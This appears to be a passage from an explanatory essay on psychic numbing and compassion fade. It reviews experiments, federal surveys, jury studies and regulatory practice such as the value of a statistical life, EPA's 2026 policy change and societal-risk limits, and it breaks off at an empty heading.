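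The decline may also depend on seeing one appeal at a time. In *Compassion for all*, Meier studied the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors see many appeals at once, and found that appeals for larger groups did better, though with diminishing returns. People who raise money for groups may differ from those who raise it for individuals in ways that his controls miss. Still, donors were giving real money, and the results fit diminishing value better than decline.

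Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed in another way. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues (2021) used software to find over 100,000 mentions of death in *The New York Times*, other online news and Reddit comments. They scored each text using nearly 14,000 words that people had rated for pleasantness and intensity. In both sets of news articles, the language was most negative when the text mentioned 10 to 99 deaths and least negative when it mentioned 1,000 or more. On Reddit, pleasantness did not change systematically with the number of deaths. In all three collections, language about 1,000 or more deaths was less intense than language about fewer than 100.

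This is better evidence about the coverage people read than about what anyone feels. Bhatia and colleagues point out that journalists follow editorial rules. An article about a thousand deaths may also describe a past war or an annual disease total, which calls for drier language than a recent bus crash. The Reddit comments are closer to ordinary people's reactions, and the main measure showed no decline in them.

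### Why would further lives count for less?

Västfjäll and colleagues adopt Slovic's explanation that the feelings that move people to help do not keep pace with the number of victims. To measure feeling without relying on self-reports, they recorded activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling. The activity was strongest for one child, much weaker for two and slightly weaker still for eight. When they controlled for this activity, the number of children no longer predicted how much people gave.

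That calculation cannot show what caused what, since someone who has already decided to give generously may smile in anticipation. Butts and colleagues' results also complicate the account. Larger groups reduced the good feeling that people expected from helping but had no significant effect on their concern for the victims, so compassion itself may not weaken as the number of victims grows.

A more specific explanation is attention. People form a detailed and coherent impression of one person, but a vaguer impression of a group. Presenting a group as a single unit should therefore restore help, and Västfjäll and colleagues found that it did. Students offered 31.8 kronor for one child, 20.0 for eight unrelated children in separate photographs, and 32.1 for the same eight children shown as a family in a single photograph. However, each group had only about 26 students. The students also thought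 the family needed help more than the unrelated children did, which may well be true of eight hungry children in one household.

Feeling cannot be the whole explanation, because people sometimes become more sensitive to the number of people in need without feeling more emotion. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) tested unit asking on 984 Americans, who imagined donating towards Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Those who were first asked how much they would give for one child offered nearly twice as much for all 20. In a separate sample, the extra question had no effect on people's emotions.

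Some people may judge a rescue by the proportion of victims it saves, which requires no emotion. This explains the water-plane ratings well and partly explains students' demands of new treatments. Only 10 per cent of those students applied a fixed proportion to every disease, but more than half lowered the proportion too little to keep the number of lives constant. Proportions cannot explain the minister's offers, because the flood projects mentioned only the people who would be saved. They also do not explain why people gave less to two children than to one when the gift would help both.

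People who value every life equally can still show the same pattern if they believe help is futile, as may have happened with the gifts for Rokia. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) connect the two explanations in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, since thinking in proportions can make real help seem useless. Butts and colleagues found that people expected their help to have less impact on larger groups, and that this partly explained why they helped those groups less. The students studied by Västfjäll and colleagues also thought a gift was slightly less likely to make a real difference to two children than to one, but this did not explain why they gave less.

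Whether a sense of futility is a bias depends on the facts. It would be a mistake in the water-plane task, where 1,500 people a day would survive in either camp. It might be correct for a donor with a few kronor, since a sum that feeds one child for a week feeds eight for less than a day.

The remaining explanation is that people deliberately suppress their emotions. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne argued in 2011 that people expect a large group to be upsetting and expensive to help, so they suppress their compassion before it becomes a burden. In their experiment, 120 participants read about one or eight children from Darfur. Those who expected a request for money felt more compassion for one child than for eight. Those who had not been told about a request felt more for the eight. This suggested that people could feel compassion for many victims if they didn't expect it to cost them money.

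Hagman and colleagues repeated that experiment with 1,177 people and did not find the pattern. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the instructions mentioned a donation. The instructions may not have worked as intended, because more than half of the people who were not told about a donation request expected one anyway. But compassion was still higher for eight when the researchers regrouped participants by what they had expected. Two of the researchers, Slovic and Västfjäll, favour limits of feeling as an explanation. The result also counts against their theory, because feelings that fade with number should have been weaker for eight children.

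In *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025) used another method to test whether people avoid empathizing with groups. Before seeing each photograph, 296 Americans chose whether to share the feelings of the people in it or simply describe their appearance. They chose to share feelings 53 per cent of the time for groups and 34 per cent for individuals, the opposite of what emotional damping predicts. The people in the photographs were not suffering, though, so participants might still avoid empathy with a crowd of famine victims. The groups also showed more varied expressions, which may have made their feelings easier to guess.

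### How strong is the case for each claim?

There is good evidence that people value each further life less. In the minister task, people offered more for more lives, but far less than in proportion, and the cap can't explain all of the gap. The large studies in which one child and eight drew equal gifts are also consistent with an extreme form of this pattern, in which further lives add nothing. How quickly the value falls is much less certain. The exponent for war deaths rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when the wording changed, so no single number describes how people value lives.

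The evidence that total concern falls as the number of victims rises is weak. Among people who each see only one appeal, those shown photos of a small group of children sometimes give slightly less than those shown one child, but large experiments have found equal donations or more compassion for the group. To establish a decline, researchers would need a large preregistered study with real money, a budget that does not limit the answers, and victim counts from one into the thousands. Until then, it is reasonable to expect that ordinary people value 10,000 lives at much less than 10,000 times the value of one, but not that they value them less than one life.

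## Do officials and other professionals respond weakly to numbers too?

Most participants who played ministers and officials in these experiments were students. People who compare programmes for a living might respond to numbers much better. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies between May and October 2021. Most were fairly senior, and all produced, interpreted or acted on evidence about government programmes as part of their jobs.

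Each official read about six imaginary programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. For each one, they chose the highest cost at which it would be worth funding, from a list of amounts between less than $1,000 and $1 billion. Each description stated how many people the programme would reach, how long its effects would last, and what kind of outcome it would change. Some programmes changed the outcome that mattered, such as enrolment in a health group. Others changed only an earlier step, such as clicks on an advertisement for the group, and their descriptions gave the chance that a click would lead to enrolment.

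Toma and Bell varied these facts at random and multiplied them to measure each programme's impact in person-years. Suppose a programme reaches a million people and makes each of them ten percentage points more likely to click. If one extra click in a hundred leads to an enrolment and the effect lasts a year, the impact is 1,000 person-years. The best version of a programme had 1,000 times the impact of the worst.

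*Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey, reports that officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact (90 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.45). An elasticity of 1 would mean that officials valued programs in proportion to their impact. At 0.33, they value a program with 1,000 times the impact only about ten times as much. Officials responded most to how long the effects lasted (0.58), and much less to the number of people reached (0.24) and the kind of outcome (0.23).

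The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* illustrates the problem with a vaccination programme that could reach either 1,000 people or 100,000. Suppose an official would pay $1 million for the smaller version. If the elasticity of 0.24 holds over the whole range, the larger version is worth 100^0.24, or about three, times as much. The official would pay about $3 million for it, and the value of reaching each person would fall from $1,000 to $30. (Toma and Bell describe their overall figure of 0.33 as a 33 per cent rise in value when impact doubles. With a constant elasticity the rise is slightly smaller, at 26 per cent.)

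Toma and Bell gave a similar survey to 500 members of the American public, whose overall elasticity was 0.21. The gap between the public and the officials could be due to chance (p = 0.147). The public's elasticity for the number of people reached was 0.32, slightly higher than the officials'. This experiment provides no evidence that professional experience makes people more responsive to how many people a programme helps.

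### Two aids that helped

Each official judged some programmes with no help and others with one of two decision aids. One aid, joint evaluation, showed two versions of the same programme on one screen, identical except for one of the three facts. The other was a calculator that converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person who would benefit. For a programme with an impact of 1,000 person-years, it would show a cost of $3 million as $3,000 per person per year. Officials could have worked out these figures themselves from the facts on the screen.

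| Elasticity of value with respect to impact | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Cost per person per year | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Both aids | not tested | 0.60 |

These gains are large, but people's valuations are still far from proportional to impact. With no aid, an official would value a programme with 100 times the impact nearly five times as much. If the official saw the programmes side by side, this would rise to about 15 times. Officials could easily tell which of two programmes was better, but they were less good at judging whether it had ten times the impact or a thousand times. Real choices are also harder, because an agency seldom compares programmes that differ in only one number and may have to weigh a literacy scheme against a clinic.

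The calculator may do little to strengthen responses to the number of people a programme reaches. Among the public, it clearly strengthened responses to how long effects lasted and to the type of outcome, but not to the number of people. Comparing programmes side by side did strengthen responses to that number.

Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials gave to low-impact programmes, while the best programmes kept roughly the value they had without help. This suggests that unaided officials overvalued small programmes more than they undervalued large ones. On a fixed budget, either error hurts the people in the larger programme, because money that could have helped them goes to smaller programmes. Officials who had used an aid were no more responsive when they later judged programmes without one, so an agency would have to build the comparison into every decision.

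### Difficulty or a lack of feeling?

Toma and Bell blame the difficulty of the judgement. In their model, an official starts with a rough idea of what such a programme is worth and moves only part of the way towards the evidence. An official who starts at $3 million and moves a third of the way on a logarithmic scale will settle on about $14 million if the evidence implies a value of $300 million, and about $650,000 if it implies $30,000. The official therefore undervalues large programmes and overvalues small ones, despite caring equally about everyone they would help.

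The aids' success is the best evidence for this account, because neither aid gave officials any reason to care more about the people in the programme. Officials who felt more certain of an answer or who judged programmes in their own field also responded more to impact. Among the public, people who were better with numbers responded more. Spending longer on the questions made no difference, so carelessness is probably not the main cause.

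Career incentives can't explain why the calculator changed officials' answers. Launching a new programme could help an official's career however many people it reaches, which might be a good reason to value programmes less than proportionally, but that reward would be the same with or without a calculator on the screen. Toma and Bell also asked 250 other members of the public how much the value of a programme should rise when its impact rises tenfold. The typical answer was tenfold, and people expected others to come close, at ninefold. They accepted the proportional standard but didn't realise how far short of it people's answers fell.

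These results fit poorly with Slovic's emotional explanation. The officials responded just as weakly to the chance that a click would lead to an enrolment as they did to the number of people reached, and there is no reason to expect compassion to rise in proportion to that chance. Their answers can be explained without emotion, but emotion could still matter in other decisions, since Toma and Bell did not measure feelings and a one-line description of a programme probably arouses few. The two explanations imply different remedies. If officials respond weakly because the numbers are hard to evaluate, an agency needs better tables more than it needs photographs that arouse emotion.

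### Local officials and doctors

Officials respond strongly to some numbers. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American city and county employees pairs of imaginary programmes, with up to 15 facts about each, and asked which, if either, they would recommend. The employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. No other fact had even a third of that influence. Favourable rather than unfavourable politics raised the likelihood by about nine points, and low rather than high cost raised it by about six. Evidence from a randomised experiment raised it by only two points compared with evidence from a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance.

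The employees also cared little whether a study had 20 participants or 5,000. This is not psychic numbing, because the number of participants affects how far to trust a study's result, and the tables didn't show how many people the programme would help.

The findings on wording are more relevant. Programmes with large effects gained more than ten points when the tables gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. A measure that cuts deaths from two in 10,000 people to one in 10,000 reduces them by 50 per cent, or by 0.01 percentage points. The first description sounds far more impressive, but readers cannot tell from either one whether the measure would save one life or a thousand. Only 0.7 per cent of the employees Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, so the exact figures may not hold for local government as a whole.

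Doctors treat patients one at a time but also write guidelines for thousands. In 1990, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that doctors and students often made different decisions for one patient than for a group of similar patients. In one scenario, students were more likely to recommend a risky treatment with good average results for one woman with a blood condition than for many such women. These choices seem inconsistent, because the balance of risk and benefit is the same for each woman. But this differs from psychic numbing, because nobody had to judge how much more it matters to help many women than to help one.

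Later researchers mostly failed to find the difference. In 1994, Hux, Levinton and Naylor found no evidence that doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug to one patient differed from their willingness to recommend it in a guideline. In 2000, Michael DeKay and colleagues repeated the blood-condition scenario with enough people to detect the original effect and found no significant difference.

In a further experiment, 69 junior doctors and medical students ranked nine imaginary flu vaccines and no vaccine, for either one patient or 1,000. All the vaccines had better average results than no vaccine, but some patients would have a reaction twice as bad as flu. The doctors and medical students ranked no vaccine about equally low in both cases, and so did 99 undergraduates. There is little good evidence that moving from one patient to many changes the decision when each patient faces the same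 risks and benefits.

### Do juries punish less when more people are hurt?

Juries give ordinary people a say in legal punishment. In 2010, the psychologists Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell reported that people recommend lighter punishment when a crime harms more victims. They called this the scope-severity paradox.

Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* describes one of their experiments, in which 60 people judged a financial adviser who had betrayed his clients. They thought the crime less serious when it had 30 victims than when it had three. They also imagined a typical victim in less detail, listing about three fewer traits on average. When the researchers made the victims easier to identify, having more victims no longer reduced the punishment, but it didn't increase it either. *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* (2010), an announcement from Nordgren's own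 school, the Kellogg School of Management, presents the research as a study of why individual victims move people more than crowds do. This experiment can't establish that they do, because it compared three victims with 30 and had no case with a single victim.

Nordgren and McDonnell then examined 136 American jury verdicts from 2000 to 2009 against companies that had exposed people to poisons such as asbestos and lead paint. Juries ordered higher punitive damages, the part of an award meant to punish, when fewer people had been harmed. These were real cases with real money at stake, but companies that harm many people may differ from those that harm a few. The columnist Ben Goldacre, in an article reproduced in the British union federation TUC's *Multiple killers face lower penalties*, suggested that companies that harm many may be larger, with better lawyers and responsibility that is easier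 to deny. Companies also settle many claims before trial. If they settle the worst mass poisonings, those that reach a jury will be the ones in which the company looks less guilty.

Konis, Haran and colleagues tested the idea with new stories in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* (2016). They asked 127 people about a dentist who goes fishing and postpones the appointments of patients in pain. Participants rated their support for suspending his licence and for suing him, and named the smallest fair compensation for each patient. The table's last column multiplies that amount by the number of patients.

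| Patients harmed | Support for sanctions | Compensation per patient | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.72 | $2,562 | $2,562 |
| 3 | 3.23 | $981 | $2,943 |
| 10 | 4.15 | $1,444 | $14,444 |

Support for sanctions was lower when the dentist had harmed several patients instead of one, which resembles compassion fade. Total compensation rose with the number of patients, but less than proportionally, which fits psychophysical numbing. The same people appear to respond to numbers differently depending on whether they are asked to punish or to compensate.

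The lower support for sanctions may also have a sensible explanation. A dentist with one patient waiting could have treated her and still gone fishing, so his choice looks more callous. Konis and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a story about a negligent financial adviser whose clients each lost $2,500. Ratings of the harm, broken trust and guilt averaged 6.3 out of 10 when there was one client and 5.6 when there were five. But participants rated each client's experience and did not choose a punishment, so the result doesn't show whether they would have punished the adviser less for harming all five.

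Emotional numbing doesn't fit the dentist's case well, because participants reported as much anger and sympathy when he had harmed one patient as when he had harmed ten. However, they answered the questions about their feelings last, and punishing him first might have reduced their anger.

Results look less paradoxical in mock trials with several plaintiffs. According to The Jury Expert, Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens found in 1988 that a badly injured plaintiff received less when others joined the case, but that the total award was greater. For *The effects of jury size, evidence complexity, and note taking* (2002), they showed a trial with either one or four plaintiffs to 567 people in juries of six or twelve. Six-person juries that took no notes awarded multiple plaintiffs the most. The amount a group of victims receives can therefore depend on procedural details such as jury size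 and note taking.

Discussion does not reliably bring awards into line with the harm either. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes experiments with more than 600 mock juries. Jurors tended to agree about how badly a defendant had behaved, but their awards were erratic, and deliberation pushed them upwards. Like Toma and Bell's officials, the jurors seem to have had trouble turning a judgement into a sum of money.

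### Per-person figures and pictures

Large totals may be easier to judge when they are divided into amounts per person. The richest tenth of Americans own about three times as much as everyone else combined. Since there are nine times as many people in the other group, the average person in the richest tenth owns about 27 times as much as the average person outside it. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* reports that people who saw the equivalent per-person figure were more in favour of redistributing wealth than those who saw the totals. Toma and Bell also cite experiments in which people found it easier to tell government spending totals apart when the sums were given per person.

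How large a total seems depends on what it is divided by. Dividing a large programme's cost by the number of people it helps makes the programme look like good value. But dividing a hazard's 1,000 deaths by a country's population of 100 million gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is easy to dismiss. AI companies face the same choice when they report a rare harm as a rate or a count. A decision-maker who wants to give each death equal weight needs the total as well as the rate.

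Designers have also tried to make large numbers more moving. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed 460 people a video of about five and a half minutes on the humanitarian crisis in Somalia, then let them donate any part of a real $2 bonus. People gave an average of $1.02 after a video with photographs and stories of individuals, $0.86 after one with charts and statistics, and $0.75 after one that mixed the two. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant.

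The low gifts after the mixed video resemble the original finding that statistics reduced gifts to Rokia. But the mixed video contained only half as much of the human stories, so either the missing stories or the added charts could explain the drop. Feelings explain little of it, because the mixed video did not make people significantly less upset than the stories did, and it still reduced gifts when Lee-Robbins and Adar controlled for how upset people were.

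*From Statistics to Individuals* (Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues, 2026) notes that charts representing each victim with a separate symbol have mostly produced inconclusive results. It presents a virtual reality design in which a viewer starts with a bar chart of women killed in suspected femicides in France, zooms in until each woman becomes a square, and finally walks among life-sized figures and reads about how each woman died. A qualitative user study found promise for deeper understanding and emotional engagement. To learn whether the display corrects numbing, researchers would have to vary the number of victims and measure whether viewers' judgements change in proportion.

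### From survey answers to real decisions

The federal survey is the most direct evidence on officials, but it recorded first impressions. Participants answered alone and spent no real money, and their median completion time was 23 minutes. Officials often study a real programme for months and discuss it with colleagues, which might make them more responsive to its size, though politics and tight budgets could make them less responsive. Where an agency applies cost-benefit rules, an official's intuition may not determine the final figure.

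Only 13 per cent of the 1,469 people invited took part. They were probably more interested in evidence than those who didn't, and many knew that the researchers had approached them because they worked with evidence. Both would tend to make the results look better than is typical of government. About half of the participants worked in education or health, and they judged benefits such as enrolment and care, and seldom a danger that might kill thousands.

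None of these experiments asked anyone to judge a harm from AI. An AI regulator or a company's safety staff would probably also respond weakly to numbers when assessing unfamiliar hazards one at a time, because the officials had this difficulty with more than one kind of programme. The size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by adapting the federal survey to AI incidents with different numbers of victims. Toma's *Policymakers Lab* describes a panel at the University of Warwick that already recruits public servants and politicians for short surveys of this kind.

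## How do institutions count lives, and does procedure correct the bias?

An official with a rule to follow does not have to rely on a feeling about what 1,000 lives are worth. The most widely used rule is the value of a statistical life, which economists often estimate from the pay that workers give up for safer jobs. Suppose 100,000 workers would each accept $142 less in annual pay for a job that lowers their risk of death that year by one in 100,000. Together they would give up $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

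The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values preventing one death at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. Analysts multiply this figure by the number of deaths they expect a measure to prevent, so preventing 1,000 deaths is worth $14.2 billion. A safety rule that costs $5 billion therefore fails the cost-benefit test if it would save 100 people and passes if it would save 1,000. The value rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, which is a scope elasticity of 1, whereas the federal officials who judged programmes by intuition had an elasticity of 0.33.

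Multiplying lives saved by a fixed sum also leaves out the size of the surrounding problem. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, by Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, describes a 1999 experiment on whether antilock brakes should be compulsory in new cars. People thought the brakes had to save more lives to justify the requirement when they believed that braking accidents killed more people each year. An analyst using a fixed sum per life would reach the same answer however many people the accidents killed.

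Psychology can still affect the calculation. Some economists estimate the value of a life from surveys instead of wages, asking people what they would pay to reduce their own risk. Someone should pay about twice as much for twice the reduction, but James Hammitt and John Graham found in a 1999 review that answers usually rose by much less. A survey about a tiny reduction in risk therefore tends to produce a higher value per life than one about a larger reduction. This changes the value assigned to each life, but 1,000 lives still count 1,000 times as much as one.

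### What American agencies do in 2026

Presidents of both parties have told agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* traces the requirement to Ronald Reagan in 1981. Bill Clinton revised it in 1993, and Donald Trump extended it to more agencies in 2025. The White House also issues guidance on how to do the analysis. According to Robinson, the Biden administration finished an update in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025.

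In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, two air pollutants that contribute to early deaths. To value the deaths a rule prevents, analysts estimate how many tons of pollution it removes, how much less of it people breathe, and how many fewer people die as a result. They then multiply the number of deaths prevented by the value of a statistical life. The agency stopped at an earlier step, without lowering its value for a life. In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) promised to keep estimating the tons but to leave out the money "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling". Robinson points out that people can learn almost nothing about health from tons alone.

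In its turbine analysis, EPA estimated that the rule would save turbine owners between $6 million and $87 million, depending on its assumptions. By 2032, total emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, could be about 765 tons lower or 220 tons higher than without the rule. These figures don't show whether the rule would increase or reduce deaths. The rule's effect is probably small, but EPA took the same approach when it repealed its 2024 amendments to the limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026).

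EPA has a reasonable point about uncertainty. When detailed modelling wasn't practical, it multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton released near a city harms more people than one released in a remote area. EPA also argues that the effects of pollution are harder to estimate now that the air is cleaner, and that single figures gave the public a false sense of precision. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that EPA is attacking peer-reviewed methods it used for decades.

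As Robinson argues, an agency that is uncertain about benefits should publish a range, because leaving them out encourages people to treat them as zero. Her example is EPA's recent standard for fine particles. The agency expected the standard to prevent at least 2,000 deaths in 2032, with benefits of over $22 billion and costs of about $590 million that year. At $14.2 million a life, preventing just 42 deaths would cover the costs, so the estimate of 2,000 would have to be nearly fifty times too high before the costs exceeded the benefits.

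EPA administrator Lee Zeldin responded to the criticism by saying that the agency "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits" (ABC News, 2026). But without an estimate, nobody outside the agency can check how much weight those lives receive. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that the air rules in question account for most of the lives saved by recent EPA regulations. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, also objects that the change removes cost-benefit analysis from a core set of EPA rules.

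Outside researchers have tried to supply the missing numbers. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) modelled the rollback of greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants, together with a proposed weakening of other vehicle pollution standards. It estimates that the extra fine particles and ozone would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. For the power plant rollback alone, the lost health benefits are worth more than twice EPA's estimate of the savings. These figures depend on forecasts of energy demand and car sales decades ahead, but critics can use them to argue about the number of deaths.

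Another agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, issued guidance in 2024 that valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice that of an adult. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026, citing weak evidence, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify rules (Federal Register, 2026). A doubled value for children may be defensible, since they have more years to lose. With or without the doubling, the total value stays proportional to the number of children.

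### When regulators count a disaster as worse than the sum of its deaths

The value of a statistical life depends only on expected deaths, so it gives 1,000 car accidents that kill one person each the same weight as one explosion that kills 1,000. Some safety regulators treat the explosion as worse and limit societal risk, the yearly chance that a hazardous site will kill many people at once. Dutch authorities have long used a guideline that lowers the acceptable chance with the square of the number of deaths. The last column below assumes that each accident kills exactly the number shown.

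| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Under one kind of limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely, whereas a proportional limit would make it ten times less likely. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a benchmark that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts usually extend it to other death tolls in proportion.

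The Dutch guideline reverses psychophysical numbing. On a squared scale, one accident that kills 10,000 people scores ten times as much as ten accidents that kill 1,000 each, but on the square-root scale it scores less than the ten combined. The guideline applies to each site separately, so it does not limit the total risk to the country. If 1,000 independent sites each just met it, the yearly chance that at least one of them would kill 100 or more people would be about one in 10,000.

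In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff object to any formula that measures an accident's seriousness by its death toll alone. They argue that an accident also matters as a signal of further danger. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident killed nobody directly, but it changed the American nuclear industry because people took it as a warning about other reactors. A train crash that kills dozens may have little wider effect if people already understand the risks of rail travel.

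Responding to a signal can be rational. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that a new type of plant has a design flaw. A flawed plant has a one-in-100 chance of an accident each year, and a sound one has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the first plant has an accident in its first year, even one that kills nobody, the chance that the design is flawed rises from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. With 100 more plants of the same design, the expected number of accidents rises from one every fifty years to one every two years.

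A strong reaction to a single death can therefore make sense when the death reveals a fault that threatens many others. This reasoning does not support a strong reaction that only helps the victim's family. Judging which deaths reveal such a fault also takes care, because the public may overestimate the wider risk shown by an accident with an unfamiliar technology and underestimate the risk shown by yet another road death.

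In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich (2017) question whether the public wants extra protection against disasters. They reviewed studies that asked people to compare one large accident with many small ones causing the same total number of deaths, and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it. They also show that such an aversion can conflict with fairness. In their example, a planner must choose between two plans for two people on an island. Under the first, exactly one of them will die. Under the second, a coin toss decides whether both die or both live. Each plan has one expected death. A planner averse to catastrophe prefers the first plan, but the second is fairer in the sense that both people share the same fate.

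Regulators can still have good reasons for stricter limits on disasters. An explosion that injures thousands may overwhelm hospitals, so that people die who would have survived a smaller accident. An analyst can include those deaths in the expected total and still give every life the same weight. The review casts doubt on the common defence that a squared limit reflects what the public wants.

### Leaders who know the numbers

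Numbing cannot fully explain why governments neglect mass death, because leaders often know how many people are dying and say they must act. Slovic attributes this gap between words and action to the prominence effect. When people choose between options that differ in several ways, they often decide by the consideration that seems most important and easiest to defend, and barely weigh the others.

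Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic demonstrated the effect in 1988 with two imaginary road safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the expensive programme. Other people saw the same information with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers nearly always valued preventing the extra 70 casualties at less than $43 million. People gave more weight to money when matching the programmes than when choosing between them.

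In Slovic's account of genocide, security is the prominent consideration. A president may sincerely value foreign lives, but when he decides whether to send troops, he has to weigh those lives against his own soldiers' safety, the cost and the political risk, which are all immediate and easy to defend. He then decides not to intervene, and he might have made the same decision even if he had felt the full weight of the deaths.

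The theory is plausible but hard to test on governments. In the road safety experiment, casualties were the prominent consideration, which led people to spend more to prevent them. In Slovic's account of genocide, the prominent consideration leads leaders to do less to save lives. Because the theory can explain either outcome, testing it requires identifying the prominent consideration before the decision, and nobody has a method for doing that with governments.

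American plans for nuclear war show how an institution can estimate deaths without using the estimate to guide its decisions. Slovic cites Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with the planners in the 1960s. Between 1955 and 1961, the expected death toll from carrying out the plan rose from about 15 million to more than 200 million, because the military replaced atomic bombs with far more powerful hydrogen bombs. By Ellsberg's account, nobody had judged the extra deaths necessary. The new bombs were cheaper, and planners aimed them at the same targets. Slovic treats this as numbness, but it could also happen in an organisation whose planners were responsible for destroying targets and did not have to justify the number of deaths.

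### Blame, budgets and courts

Drug regulators have a different reason to give less weight to the many. Suppose a new heart drug would save 10,000 people a year and kill 100 through side effects. If the regulator approves it, doctors can identify some of the 100, and the families of those patients will know whom to blame. If the regulator spends another year on tests, 10,000 people die of what looks like ordinary heart disease, and almost none of their families know that a drug would have saved them. The delay causes 9,900 more deaths than approval would, but approval is more dangerous to an official's career.

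Alexander Schmidt, head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained in 1974 that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. An official who cares equally about everyone could still respond to these incentives. The public's psychology may still matter indirectly, since the official's fear of blame depends on which deaths other people notice.

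The FDA may be too cautious about drugs for some diseases and not cautious enough about others. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict the approval test should be if the agency balanced the harm from approving bad drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, the best figure was between 24 and 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. A simple fear of blame would make the agency too strict about both diseases. Patients can also change the incentives. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists drew attention to people who were dying for want of a drug, and the FDA sped up access to new treatments.

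Elected politicians have similar reasons to neglect prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Voters know when they have received relief, but they don't see the damage that preparedness prevented, so they don't credit the president for it.

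Separate budgets can have the same result even when nobody fears blame. One department may run out of money for a cheap vaccine while another pays for expensive pollution controls, because neither can spend the other's funds. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that 185 American life-saving measures cost $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 57,000 deaths. Spending the same money on the measures that saved the most lives per dollar could have prevented another 60,000. Agencies might have contributed to this waste even if each valued every life correctly within its own budget.

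Courts deal with one claimant at a time, which can leave victims in a large group without a remedy. Suppose a factory's emissions raise the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 140. The factory has made 40 people ill, but the chance that it caused any particular patient's cancer is only 40 in 140, or 29 per cent. American claimants must usually show that the defendant more probably than not caused their injury, so all 140 could lose. If cancers had risen to 250, the chance would be 60 per cent, and all 250 might win. A company could therefore pay nothing if it caused 40 cancers, but once it had caused more than 100, it could also have to pay for the 100 it did not cause.

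Rules about who may sue can also exclude most of the people a company has wronged. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The US Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses to seek damages for the false marking. The majority held that the other 6,332 had not suffered concrete harm, because nobody else had seen the error in their files. Judges set such limits partly to leave general complaints to elected lawmakers. But a harm that gives each person only a small chance of injury may then go unanswered unless a regulator acts.

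### Should identified people come first?

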